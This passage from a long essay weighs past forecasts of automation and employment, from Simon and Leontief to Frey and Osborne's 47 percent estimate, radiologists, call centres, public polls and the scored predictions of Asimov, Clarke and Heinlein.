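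The argument works as long as computer time is scarce. If computers become cheap enough to do both jobs, the company needs neither worker. People would still have a comparative advantage in something, but the principle doesn't guarantee that the work would pay a living wage.

American employment grew from 66 million in 1960 to 107 million in 1985, and the share of people aged 16 and over with jobs rose from 56 to 60 percent. But unemployment in 1985 was 7.2 percent, which few economists would call full employment. Simon had written in a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books that it was below 4 percent. The income forecast comes from the same letter. He did not specify whose income, but his figures start at about the median American family income of the mid-1960s and double every twenty years. By 1986, median family income had grown by only about a fifth after inflation.

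Simon was badly wrong about what computers would be able to do but largely right about employment and the kinds of jobs people would have. This is mostly the opposite of the usual view that inventions are easier to predict than their effects. But on employment he predicted that things would stay the same, which is much easier than predicting a change. The outcome also did not test his main argument, that people would keep their jobs even if machines could do everything, because machines could not do everything in 1985.

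### Robots, computers and the end of work

Microprocessors and industrial robots revived the fear of unemployment in the early 1980s. *The future of work* (1982), in the US government's Monthly Labor Review, described a coming "robot revolution". The law professor Lewis Solomon wrote that millions of Americans might not be needed for any job, but gave no date. The Marxist economist Ernest Mandel reported that OECD studies predicted robots would cut 4 to 8 percent of Western jobs by the 1990s. As Mandel pointed out, this figure excluded the jobs created by making robots, so it cannot be judged as a forecast of total employment.

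Wassily Leontief, another Nobel laureate in economics, thought the usual measure of productivity was misleading. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable* (Leontief 1979), he used telephone operators as an example. Calls completed per operator would rise until only one operator remained, then become infinite when the company dismissed her.

In 1986 Leontief and Faye Duchin published the most careful forecast of the period. They divided the economy into industries and estimated how many workers each one needed for a unit of output:

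workers needed = Σ (workers per unit of output × output), added over all industries

They then kept consumer and government purchases the same and changed the number of workers needed per unit of output as computers and robots spread. With rapid automation, the economy would need 11 million (8.5 percent) fewer workers in 1990 and 20 million (11.7 percent) fewer in 2000 than with the old technology.

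Leontief and Duchin described an economy that would need more workers in 2000 than in 1990 even with rapid automation, so their figure of 20 million was not a prediction that total employment would fall. If 20 million is 11.7 percent of the workers needed without that automation, the total for 2000 is about 171 million, and automation would reduce it to about 151 million. The same calculation gives about 118 million for 1990. Actual employment was 119 million in 1990 and 137 million in 2000.

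Their forecast cannot be judged because it compares the actual economy with one that never existed. The popular version, which predicted that total employment would fall, was wrong.

In *The End of Work* (1995), the American writer Jeremy Rifkin predicted that mass employment in the market economy would probably disappear from nearly all industrial nations in less than a century. The forecast runs to the 2090s, but the evidence so far is against it. American unemployment fell from 5.6 percent in 1995 to 4 percent in 2000, and world employment has grown by about a billion people since the book came out.

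Rifkin gave nearer dates for factory work in an essay based on the book. He expected less than 12 percent of the American workforce to be on the factory floor within ten years, and less than 2 percent of the world's workforce by 2020. The American prediction came true on time, since all of manufacturing, including office staff, employed about 11.5 percent of American workers in 2005. The world figure is still above 10 percent, so that prediction has not come true. Much of the work that left American factories went to other countries.

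### Forecasts for 2020 to 2025

In their 2014 canvassing, Pew and Elon asked whether AI applications and robots would have "displaced more jobs than they have created by 2025". Of 1,896 respondents, 48 percent answered yes and 52 percent no, according to Pew Research Center's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014).

Most people on both sides expected AI and robotics to spread through health care, transport, customer service and the home. They disagreed mainly about what people would do once that happened. Vint Cerf of Google, who expected technology to create more jobs than it destroyed, thought self-driving cars were very likely by 2025 and correctly expected internet searches to become conversations. Stowe Boyd, a technology analyst who feared mass displacement of workers, expected self-driving vehicles to put taxi and truck drivers out of work and cited Frey and Osborne's estimate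 of how many jobs machines could do.

Others voted no because they expected little automation. Jari Arkko, an internet engineer at Ericsson, thought twelve years was too short to deploy some of the machines on a significant scale. The 52 percent who voted no therefore include both this group and people who expected a lot of automation and plenty of new jobs.

The technology journalist John Markoff wanted to answer "too hard to predict", which was also not among the options. He asked who would have guessed fifteen years earlier that search engine optimisation would become a significant kind of job.

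American employment grew from 146 million in 2014 to about 163 million in 2025. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who had jobs rose from about 77 to nearly 81 percent, and unemployment fell from 6.2 percent to a little over 4. Respondents who predicted masses of unemployable people by 2025 were wrong, at least about the United States, where most of them probably lived. The literal question cannot be answered, because in 2014 the economy was still recovering from the 2008 financial crisis and would have added jobs anyway.

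Like the vote on privacy in the same canvassing, this one was too close to even to offer much guidance.

Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, agreed with Keynes. He expected robots to shorten the working week and leave the number of jobs, adjusted for population, about the same. The average week for American private-sector employees fell by less than 20 minutes, from 34.5 hours in 2014 to about 34.2 in 2025.

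The World Economic Forum published actual totals. It asked large employers how they expected their workforces to change, and scaled up the answers.

| Published | Period | Jobs lost | Jobs created | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2015 to 2020 | 7.1 million | 2 million | −5.1 million |
| 2018 | 2018 to 2022 | 75 million | 133 million | +58 million |
| 2020 | 2020 to 2025 | 85 million | 97 million | +12 million |

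None of these forecasts can be judged. The first predicted a net loss of 5.1 million jobs across 15 economies with about 1.9 billion workers. That is about 0.3 percent of those workers, too small a change to separate from the pandemic, which eliminated more than 100 million jobs worldwide in 2020 alone. The other two forecasts depend on why employers created or cut each job, which no official survey records. The forecast also changed by 63 million jobs between 2016 and 2018, probably more because of new methods and wider coverage than new evidence about machines.

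### Late machines or an economy that adjusted

Forecasts of mass unemployment could have failed because the machines arrived late or because people found other work. Growth in output per hour helps to distinguish these explanations. It should have been slower than the forecasters expected if the machines were late, and about as fast as they expected if people found other work, in which case consumers should also have bought the extra output.

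Much of the failure of the 1960s predictions came from expecting technological change too soon. Simon's all-purpose machines did not arrive, and productivity grew more slowly than the Committee expected. The Committee reported that output per hour had been growing by more than 3.5 percent a year and expected that growth to speed up. But from 1964 to 1969, total output grew by about 4.8 percent a year and the number of workers by about 2.4 percent, so output per worker grew by only about 2.4 percent a year. It grew even more slowly in the late 1970s.

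Adjustment better explains Keynes's error, since his forecast of output was good. It also explains farming, where the machines certainly arrived. The share of Americans who farmed had fallen from 50 to 7 percent in seventy years, according to the economist Yale Brozen, quoted in Time's *The Cybernated Generation*, but unemployment had not risen by a similar amount.

The late 1990s are a cleaner test because computers were spreading quickly and American productivity growth sped up after two slow decades. Unemployment fell to its lowest level in thirty years. In the early 2000s, productivity grew even faster, but employment stagnated for several years after a mild recession. Fast productivity growth has accompanied both strong and weak job growth, so forecasters can't infer one from the other.

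Both explanations apply to the 2014 canvassing. Driverless vehicles were late, and the office software that did spread left total employment growing.

The blog Work's New Age (2014) argued that the Committee had been early rather than wrong, and that there was no good reason to expect full employment this century. American unemployment fell to 3.4 percent less than nine years later. The broader argument that the job losses are still to come is harder to dismiss, because economies have so far had to adjust only to machines that could do part of what people do.

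### Losses inside a stable total

Total employment can hold steady while some workers never recover from losing their jobs. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in the early 1980s. Several years later, these workers were still earning about a quarter less than they would have otherwise. Few of them had lost their jobs to automation alone, but factory workers whose skills nobody needs are in much the same position whatever the cause.

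The Committee was wrong about total employment, but it was right that official unemployment figures left out people who had given up looking for work. It also warned that their number was rising. In 1964 about 3 percent of American men aged 25 to 54 neither had a job nor were looking for one. By 2024 it was about 11 percent. The overall share of people in work still rose over this period because so many women took jobs. Economists disagree about how much of the change among men is due to automation, since trade, disability, prison records and low wages all play a part.

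The 1966 commission expected total employment to hold up, but it still recommended a minimum family income and public jobs for people who could not find other work.

Predictions that automation will destroy jobs and predictions that workers will find other jobs can both be right, as the case of telephone operators shows. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross compared American cities that switched from operators to dial telephones at different times between 1920 and 1940. Young women who entered the labour market after the switch were about as likely to find work as before, often as secretaries or in restaurants. But women who were already operators at the time of the switch were more likely, ten years later, to be in worse-paid work or to have no job.

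## Predicting which occupations machines would take over

Even an accurate forecast of total employment would have done little to help a telephone operator in 1920 predict whether her own occupation would shrink. Forecasters of individual occupations usually start from exposure, the degree to which a machine could do a job's tasks, whether or not anyone loses the job.

### Exposure and its possible results

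*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) presents a new index of exposure to AI, based on which tasks people could do much faster, at comparable quality, with help from an AI system. The paper treats displacement, actual adoption and wages as separate matters.

Translators are highly exposed to automation because software can now draft most routine translations, but this exposure could affect them in different ways. One translator might lose the job, which is displacement. Another might keep it but earn less per page, because customers will pay only for corrections. A third might earn the same for different tasks, such as checking drafts and advising clients. Cheaper translation might also attract enough new customers to give translators more work. According to figures Michael Handel compiled in 2022 for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of interpreters and translators grew by 49 percent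 between 2008 and 2018, while machine translation was improving quickly.

An exposure score is therefore close to a capability forecast, because it leaves out adoption and demand.

### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

The best-known scores come from the University of Oxford. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 US occupations, which covered 97 percent of American jobs. They worked in four steps:

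1. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand. They asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the tasks of each job, given enough data. An occupation got a 1 only if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, and otherwise a 0. They chose the occupations they felt most confident about.
2. They picked nine ratings from O*NET, a US government database that describes what each occupation requires. The ratings stood for three things that machines did badly: handling objects in awkward places, being creative, and dealing with people. They included finger dexterity, originality and persuasion.
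3. They trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases from examples, on the nine ratings and the 70 labels.
4. They used it to give all 702 occupations a probability, and called those at 0.7 or above high risk.

The classifier first gives each occupation a number, f, which rises as its ratings come to resemble those of the jobs labelled 1. It then converts f into a probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

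The probability of automation is 0.5 when f is 0 and 0.88 when f is 2. An occupation is classed as high-risk when f is above about 0.85. High-risk occupations accounted for 47 percent of US jobs, medium-risk ones for 19 percent and low-risk ones for 33 percent.

Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on half of the labelled occupations and tested it on the rest, using a hundred different splits. Given one occupation labelled 1 and another labelled 0, the classifier ranked them correctly about 89 percent of the time. The labels therefore followed a consistent pattern, but the test could not show that they were right, because it compared the classifier only with the opinions of the people who had trained it.

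In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland (2019) doubted many of those opinions. The group had labelled accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although the job includes interviewing staff and interpreting how an organisation is performing. Frey and Osborne had also argued that machines would struggle with manual dexterity, yet their scores tended to be higher for jobs that needed more of it. The headline figure also depended on the cut-off for high risk. Using slightly different employment data, Coelli and Borland found 64 percent of jobs at high risk with a cut-off of 0.5, and 31 percent with a cut-off of 0.9.

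Another objection is that machines take over tasks more often than whole occupations. *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries* argues that many supposedly high-risk occupations contain a substantial share of tasks that are hard to automate. Later work by the same researchers, which used workers' own reports of their tasks, put only 9 percent of US jobs at risk. That figure may be too low, because the data sorted workers into just 39 broad groups, which blurs differences between occupations.

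### Whether 47 percent was a dated prediction

Frey and Osborne wrote that the high-risk jobs were potentially automatable "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", which from 2013 means by some time between 2023 and 2033. They also wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", since that would also depend on wages, regulation and public acceptance. By their account, the 47 percent figure is a loosely dated forecast of the share of employment that machines could replace, and nobody can judge its accuracy yet.

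Newspapers and governments often repeated Frey and Osborne's estimate as a forecast that 47 percent of jobs would disappear. That forecast has been wrong so far, as total employment has grown. Frey and Osborne are partly to blame for the misreading, because they called their probabilities "a rough timeline" and wrote that occupations with high probabilities were likely to lose workers to computers relatively soon.

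Frey and Osborne predicted that "legal writing and truck driving will soon be automated". AI systems now draft legal documents routinely, but people still drive nearly all trucks. Frey and Osborne also thought computers were unlikely to replace workers in highly creative jobs within two decades, and gave mathematicians as an example of people whose work required creativity. AI systems now prove important theorems, but this does not show that employers need fewer mathematicians.

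In 2013, low-paid jobs that needed little education looked the most vulnerable. More recent exposure scores, designed for language models, tend to be higher for jobs that need more education. A worker who used the 2013 list to choose a safe career might have chosen one of the jobs that AI could soon help with most.

### Slower growth, but few disappearances

Exposure scores can still be useful if they rank occupations in roughly the right order. Checking this requires testing separately whether high-risk jobs grew more slowly than others and whether they disappeared.

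| Study | Occupations | Period | Growth in high-risk jobs | Growth in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coelli and Borland | 701 in the US | 2013–18 | 7.4% | 10.9% (all others) |
| OECD | 38 in each of 21 countries | 2012–19 | 6% | 18% (the less risky half) |
| Handel | 27 often cited as at risk in the US | 2008–18 | 7.5% | 6.6% (all jobs) |

Coelli and Borland tested Frey and Osborne's scores against employment growth. Growth in high-risk occupations differed from growth in the rest by 3.5 percentage points, a gap that could have arisen by chance about one time in seven. The result was clearer when they used the full range of probabilities. Employment grew by about 13 percent in an occupation with a probability of automation near 0 and by about 6 percent in one near 1. But the scores explained only 2.4 percent of the variation in growth, and they added almost nothing once Coelli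 and Borland had sorted jobs into routine and non-routine work, as economists had done since 2003.

The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) gives stronger evidence that risk scores can rank occupations, but it tests the OECD's own scores, which put only 14 percent of jobs at high risk. Employment in the riskier half of occupations grew a third as fast as in the other half, but there were large exceptions. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk score, yet their numbers grew faster than those of every other occupation except computing professionals. Countries with more jobs at risk did not have slower employment growth overall.

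Handel selected occupations used as examples in widely read books and papers about automation, such as truck drivers, cashiers and paralegals. As a group, employment in these occupations grew slightly faster than total employment. It grew by 2.7 percent in the occupations that earlier computers had already affected, and by 13.9 percent in those that writers expected robots and AI to affect for the first time.

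The evidence on disappearance is much clearer. Between 1999 and 2018, about 80 of the 669 US occupations that Handel could follow lost more than 45 percent of their jobs. Those 80 had employed only 6 percent of workers in 1999. Telephone operators fell by 90 percent, computer operators by 83 percent, and word processors and typists by 80 percent. Most of these losses came from older technology or from trade, and even telephone operators had not disappeared entirely. The base rate for an occupation losing nearly half its jobs in two decades was therefore about one in eight, and lower for large occupations.

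Employment figures can miss job losses, because a company may dismiss some workers and hire others with different skills for the same occupation. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (Frank, Ahn and Moro, 2025) therefore used monthly records of who received unemployment benefits in each US state from 2010 to 2020. Frey and Osborne's scores explained about 0.1 percent of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations, states and months. The best single score explained 11 percent, and a statistical model that combined a dozen measures explained 30 percent.

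The combined result suggests that different scores measure different parts of the risk. A forecaster in 2013 could not have used this combination, though, because it included some scores published years later, and Frank and colleagues chose the weights after the unemployment had happened. Their data also covered broad groups of occupations, which would hide a score's success at telling two similar jobs apart.

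Results from the years since ChatGPT are mixed. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) reports on a study by Dominski and Lee, *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), which compared American workers around the start of 2023 and of 2025. Highly exposed occupations had lost employment, and people in them worked shorter hours. A 10-point rise in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. But *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) found that the British occupations with the highest exposure in 2017 had generally increased their share of employment by 2023–24. Across 86 occupations, the correlation between the rankings by exposure and by change in employment share was 0.55.

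Both findings could be correct. Most of the period studied in Britain came before ChatGPT, and the exposed occupations include many office and professional jobs that had been growing for other reasons. The period studied in the United States included high interest rates and large layoffs at technology companies, which could account for some of the losses. The effect of AI on people just starting their careers is a separate question.

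### What government agencies predicted

Agencies that advise students and lawmakers have to forecast occupations whether or not they have a good method. *Automation of America's Offices, 1985-2000* (1985), a report by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, covered the offices where about 45 million Americans then worked. It said that computers and new communication systems were fundamentally changing employment patterns and skills. According to Arulampalam (1986), in *The American Workplace in the Information Age*, Vary Coates, who worked at the Office, told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that office automation was a fundamental transformation, not just an improvement in equipment.

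That broad forecast counts as correct and on time. The number of American secretaries fell from about 3.9 million in 1983 to 2.6 million in 2000, while total clerical employment rose from about 16 million to nearly 19 million. About a quarter of workers used a computer at work in 1984, and about half did by the late 1990s. But a prediction of "fundamental changes" would also have come true if the number of secretaries had grown and other clerical jobs had disappeared, so a typist could not have used it to decide whether to retrain.

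The Bureau of Labor Statistics takes a bigger risk of being wrong by projecting employment in each occupation ten years ahead. When it evaluates old projections, it compares them with naive models, which do little more than extend past growth. Handel's figures allow a rough version of that comparison for 26 of his occupations, using a baseline that assumes each would grow or shrink by the same percentage between 2008 and 2018 as it had between 1999 and 2009.

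The Bureau's projections missed by an average of 15 percentage points and the baseline by 19. Nearly all of the Bureau's advantage came from interpreters, whose numbers had almost tripled in the earlier decade and could hardly do so again. Each method was closer for 13 of the 26 occupations. The test is slightly unfair to the Bureau, because the baseline includes growth in 2009, and the earlier figures come from a different survey. The table shows three occupations that grew and three that shrank.

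| Occupation | Change, 1999–2009 | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change, 2008–18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal financial advisors | +87% | +30% | +30% |
| Interpreters and translators | +193% | +22% | +49% |
| Customer service representatives | +23% | +18% | +32% |
| Reporters and news analysts | −20% | −6% | −28% |
| Computer programmers | −30% | −3% | −41% |
| Telemarketers | −37% | −11% | −51% |

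The Bureau was much more accurate about the group as a whole, because its overestimates for some occupations largely cancelled out its underestimates for others. It expected the group to grow by 7.8 percent, and it grew by 7.5 percent.

The Bureau did poorly at predicting steep declines. Seven of the 26 occupations shrank by more than 5 percent. The Bureau had projected growth for four of them and much too small a decline for the other three. Technology was not always the cause. The Bureau's researchers attributed the loss of telemarketing jobs mostly to "do not call" lists and caller ID, and Handel notes that companies had moved a lot of programming work abroad. Whatever the cause, a warning would have been useful to someone training to be a programmer in 2008.

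The Bureau of Labor Statistics now also considers AI when it projects employment in individual occupations. *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) explains how it did so for the 2023 to 2033 projections, which cannot be fully checked for another seven years.

### Radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. He thought it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten. Around the same time, a paper in a radiology journal warned that "in a few years there may be no specialty called radiology".

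Hinton's forecast of what software could do was partly right. Many studies have found that software can match or beat specialists at interpreting particular kinds of image, but no system does everything that a radiologist does. His advice also assumed that hospitals would soon need far fewer radiologists, which was wrong. According to American Medical Association figures that Handel cites, the number of radiologists mainly treating patients rose from 36,493 in 2016 to 37,068 in 2019.

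Demand for radiologists has remained strong. About 37,500 were treating patients on Medicare, the US health programme for older people, in 2023. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record of about 1,200 training places in diagnostic radiology, and the Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group that uses AI heavily, had more than 400 radiologists, 55 percent more than in 2016. Hinton told The New York Times that year that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Under the ten-year version of his forecast, a collapse in demand by 2029 would still count as late.

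### Call-centre workers

In April 2024 K. Krithivasan, the head of the Indian company Tata Consultancy Services, told the Financial Times that AI could leave minimal need for call centres in as little as a year. If that counts as a prediction, it was wrong, even with the extra year allowed for lateness.

But in this case employment has begun to fall, at least in the United States. The number of customer service representatives, many of whom work in call centres, dropped from about 3 million in 2019 to 2.8 million in 2024. AI chatbots may be part of the reason, but companies have also moved many of these jobs abroad.

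The Bureau of Labor Statistics underestimated the growth of customer service jobs between 2008 and 2018, then projected that they would fall by 2 percent between 2019 and 2029. It was right to predict a decline, but the decline may turn out to be several times larger than it expected.

### Why one field grew and the other shrank

A machine can do more of a customer service agent's work alone than a radiologist's. A chatbot that tells a customer when a parcel will arrive replaces a whole call. When software finds a tumour on a scan, a radiologist usually still has to check the image, compare it with earlier ones and sign the report. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and in one study of three hospitals they spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. Mistakes are also more serious in radiology, because a missed tumour can kill a patient and lead to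 a lawsuit, while a wrong answer about a parcel is easy to correct.

Demand also differs. Ageing populations need more scans, and doctors order more of them when results come back faster. Few people want to call their bank more often because someone answers sooner, and companies treat most calls as a cost to reduce.

Some invented numbers show how these differences combine. Suppose that software halves the time radiologists spend interpreting images. If that takes up 36 percent of their work, each scan now needs 82 percent of the time it did before. If the number of scans rises by 30 percent, hospitals need

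0.82 × 1.3 = 1.07,

or 7 percent *more* radiologists. Now suppose that a chatbot completes 10 percent of calls without help, and the number of calls rises by 5 percent. Call centres need

0.9 × 1.05 = 0.945,

or 5.5 percent fewer workers, although the machine took over a smaller share of their work. If the number of scans had risen by only 10 percent, hospitals would have needed about 10 percent fewer radiologists.

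Frey and Osborne ranked these two occupations in the right order, giving physicians and surgeons about a 0.4 percent probability of automation and customer service representatives 55 percent. Hinton knew far more than they did about what deep learning would soon do with images, but his forecast depended on how hospitals would use it and how many scans doctors would order.

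## Whether experts, methods and shorter horizons improve accuracy

Hinton was one of the world's leading experts on deep learning, but he was wrong about how many radiologists hospitals would need. His case may not be unusual. Wise checked American predictions from 1890 to 1940 and found that experts did only slightly better than other people, if at all. Philip Tetlock, who studied political predictions, reported in 2005 that specialists predicted events in their own field little better than educated people from other fields did.

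Experts have a clear advantage when a prediction depends on whether a machine will work, but they often know much less about what customers will pay for or what a legislature will allow.

### What the public expected of 2025

Old opinion polls offer a rough check on whether experts predict better than the public. In 1998 Gallup and USA Today asked American adults what life would be like in 2025. Evans and Saad published the answers in *Futurecasting 2025 Had Mixed Results* but did not score each one. The table covers twelve changes that are clear enough to judge. Because the predictions were for 27 years ahead, a change that happens after 2025 but by 2032 will count as late.

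| Change by 2025 | Share who expected it | Position at the end of 2025 | Majority's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A deadly new disease | 76% | COVID-19 had killed millions | Right |
| A Black US president | 69% | Barack Obama won in 2008 | Right |
| A woman US president | 66% | None | Wrong so far |
| People routinely live to 100 | 61% | US life expectancy was about 79 | Wrong so far |
| A cure for AIDS | 60% | Doctors had cured a handful of people | Wrong so far |
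| A cure for cancer | 59% | Most advanced cancers remained incurable | Wrong so far |
| A worse crime rate | 57% | Violent crime had fallen by more than a third | Wrong so far |
| Online shopping replaces stores | 56% | About 16% of retail sales were online | Wrong so far |
| Mass transit largely replaces cars | 38% | Most Americans still drove | Right |
| Most people are self-employed | 34% | About one worker in ten was | Right |
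| Ordinary people travel in space | 29% | Only astronauts and a few passengers had | Right |
| Humans make contact with aliens | 26% | None | Right |

The majority was right about six of the twelve questions. Most people expected eight of the changes, of which only two happened, and doubted the other four, none of which happened. Someone who had answered "no" to every question would have been right ten times. In the poll, 52 percent also foresaw widespread remote work. That prediction cannot be judged, because only about 14 percent of workers mainly work at home but many more do so on some days.

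The experts in Pew and Elon's canvassings about 2020 had the same weakness. They correctly rejected two scenarios, but none of the seven they accepted came true in full. The scenarios combined several claims and most of Gallup's questions to the public didn't, so these results don't prove that experts are no better than the public. A fair test would require asking both groups the same questions in the same year.

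In 1999 the Pew Research Center asked Americans similar questions, mostly about 2050. According to Axios' *Prognosticating in 1999*, three in four expected a Black president by then, and 64 percent expected a terrorist attack on the United States within 50 years. Both had happened by the end of 2008. Scoring the poll now would overstate its accuracy, because a prediction that something will happen by 2050 can come true in any year before then but can't fail until 2050. One exception may be a cure for cancer, which 81 percent expected. Axios dates that prediction to 2025, which would make it wrong so far.

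People in the two polls seem to have taken the deadline into account. About 66 percent expected a woman president by 2025, and 80 percent expected one by 2050.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Individual futurists leave longer lists of predictions than pollsters do. In 2022 Arb Research scored the nonfiction predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, asked for the work. He writes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he wanted to study thoughtful people who had made many predictions but had not become famous for being right.

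Arb collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. Its researchers searched the text for phrases typical of predictions, read through the results, and scored each prediction 2, 1 or 0, on the scale that Spicer later gave to a language model. They also rated how difficult each prediction had been:

1. Already generally known
2. The consensus among experts
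3. Speculative, but in line with a trend
4. Above the trend, or oddly detailed
5. Prescient, with no trend to go on

Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb gave these the average horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. Karnofsky's figures cover only the predictions with horizons of at least 30 years. His hit rates exclude every prediction that scored 1, the score for predictions that were ambiguous or near misses.

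Arb also separated predictions about what technology could do from predictions about how it would interact with the economy or culture. Karnofsky gives figures for all predictions and for capability predictions alone, and subtracting the second from the first gives the figures for the rest.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate | Capability | Economy and culture | Difficulty 4 or 5 |
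|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 73% | 32% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 51% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 41% | 19% | 6% |

Karnofsky's text puts Heinlein closer to 35 percent, but his counts give 32.

All three writers did worse on the economy and culture than on capability. Overall, 51 percent of their capability predictions came true, compared with 35 percent of their economic and cultural predictions. This supports Wise's finding about effects, and vague wording does not seem to explain the gap. Arb scored 13 percent of the economic and cultural predictions as ambiguous or near misses, compared with 17 percent of the capability predictions. But Clarke made most of the predictions, and Asimov's 73 percent is based on only 15.

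Some of Asimov's predictions failed because people did not adopt the technology as widely as he expected. For example, he expected moving sidewalks in city centres by 2014. Scientific American's *Asimov's Predictions from 1964* (2014) points out that airports have them but city streets do not, so engineering was not the obstacle.

The difficulty ratings are less convincing. Harder predictions should fail more often, but Asimov was right about 48 percent of his hard predictions and 42 percent of the rest, and Clarke about 58 and 45 percent. The numbers are small, so chance could explain this. The scorers also knew how everything had turned out, and they may have rated a prediction as harder when it came true than they would have if it had failed.

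Heinlein did badly only on his hard predictions, getting one of 17 right. He scored 42 percent on the others, the same as Asimov. Karnofsky complains that some of Heinlein's successes were obvious, such as his prediction that nobody would travel through time.

### Whether that record is good

Karnofsky concludes that the writers did "fine". He found Asimov impressive, Heinlein poor and Clarke in between. He argues that Kahn and Wiener's overconfidence is separate from whether people can make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. He says 40 to 50 percent is a common hit rate for such predictions, and uses this to defend taking forecasts about advanced AI seriously. He concedes that no benchmark exists for a good score, and that other readers could judge the same list differently.

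One critic scored the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists under much stricter rules. Apart from Kurzweil, only two had made enough checkable predictions for a percentage score. Patrick Dixon, a British writer on business trends, scored 10 percent. Michio Kaku, an American physicist, scored 3 percent on roughly the first half of his 1997 book *Visions*. Alvin Toffler and John Naisbitt, who wrote bestsellers about social change, were mostly too vague to score. The physicist Gerard O'Neill was specific but plainly wrong in expecting many space colonies by about 2010.

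Part of the disagreement is over near misses, which the critic counts as misses. If every prediction that scored 1 counts as wrong, the hit rates fall to 35 percent for Asimov, 40 percent for Clarke and 28 percent for Heinlein. That is too harsh, because some of those predictions were ambiguous, so the right figures lie between these and the original rates. Even the lower rates are far above 10 percent.

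The rest of the gap comes from what each scorer accepted as a prediction and whose predictions they scored. Arb gave a rating of clearly right to a passage in which the writer only asked whether computers might make professional sport less interesting to watch. It also gave credit for predictions that existing trends would continue. Arb first counted Heinlein's forecast that a continent-wide electronic "brain" would control all aircraft as right, but agreed to change it to ambiguous after a reader objected. Arb paid people who found such errors, which makes its data more trustworthy, but this could not remove all the vagueness in the original predictions.

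The critic's percentages also have weaknesses, since one person produced them from fairly short lists. They are good evidence that a reputation as a futurist doesn't guarantee accuracy, but they do little to show that long-range prediction is hopeless, because three writers whom Karnofsky chose without checking their records did several times better.

### Knowing a field from the inside

The critic also looked for people who had predicted well, and credited their success to knowing a subject in depth and studying their own past mistakes. In 2004 the software engineer Steve Yegge made nine predictions about programming and the technology industry, mostly for the next five to ten years, and about half came true. Microsoft executives foresaw in internal memos in the 1990s that the web browser could become a more important base for software than Windows, but they gave no firm dates, so their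 predictions have no hit rate.

Dixon made his forecasts without that kind of knowledge. He noticed that telephone lines were getting cheaper and concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. The trend was real, but people bought mobile phones and broadband connections instead.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The critic picked the good forecasters from memory, after they had turned out to be right. A fair test would also include people who knew just as much and were wrong, such as Steve Ballmer, who said in 2007, while running Microsoft, that the iPhone had no chance of winning significant market share. Yegge also predicted his own industry over a few years, while O'Neill and Kaku predicted many fields over decades. Inside knowledge may help people predict a technology's near future but be of little use for predicting its effects on everybody else.

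### A perfect record

The American economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of the public bets that had come due when the critic reviewed his record. He tends to wait for someone to make a rash claim and then bet against it. In 2008, for example, he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020. He won because Britain did not leave until 31 January 2020.

Suppose that each of his bets had a 95 percent chance of success. The chance of winning all 23 would be

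0.95²³ = 0.31,

or almost one in three. A perfect record would then need only moderate luck. Caplan deserves credit for finding people who would take the other side, often at even odds, because he recognised their overconfidence when they did not. But someone who bets against big changes can't warn anyone that one is coming. Asimov was wrong more often than he was right, and he told his readers in 1964 that they would one day use a telephone screen to study documents and read passages from books.

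The best measure of a prediction's difficulty would be the odds that informed people gave it at the time, which a bet roughly records. Arb's scale was an attempt to reconstruct those odds half a century later.

### Methods and shorter horizons

Studies that compare forecasting methods use larger and more varied collections of forecasts. Fye and colleagues examined technology forecasts from government, industry and other sources, and tested whether nine attributes of a forecast were associated with its accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence.

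The study looked at forecasts that named a year for an event. It counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon on either side of that year, so a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 succeeded if the event came between 2007 and 2013. About 38 percent of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, and the rate was almost the same below and above five years. Only 14 percent of forecasts more than ten years ahead succeeded, even though the rule gave them a wider window.

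Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were the most accurate, but expert forecasts had the highest share of predicted events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and that quantitative methods are best for predicting when. They also found that forecasters' dates were too late as often as they were too early. This is another reason to doubt collections of famous failures in which nearly every date was too early.

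One member of the team, Carie Mullins, had reached similar conclusions in a 2012 report for the US Defense Department. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), she also warned against forecasts without dates, measurements or events that anyone could test.

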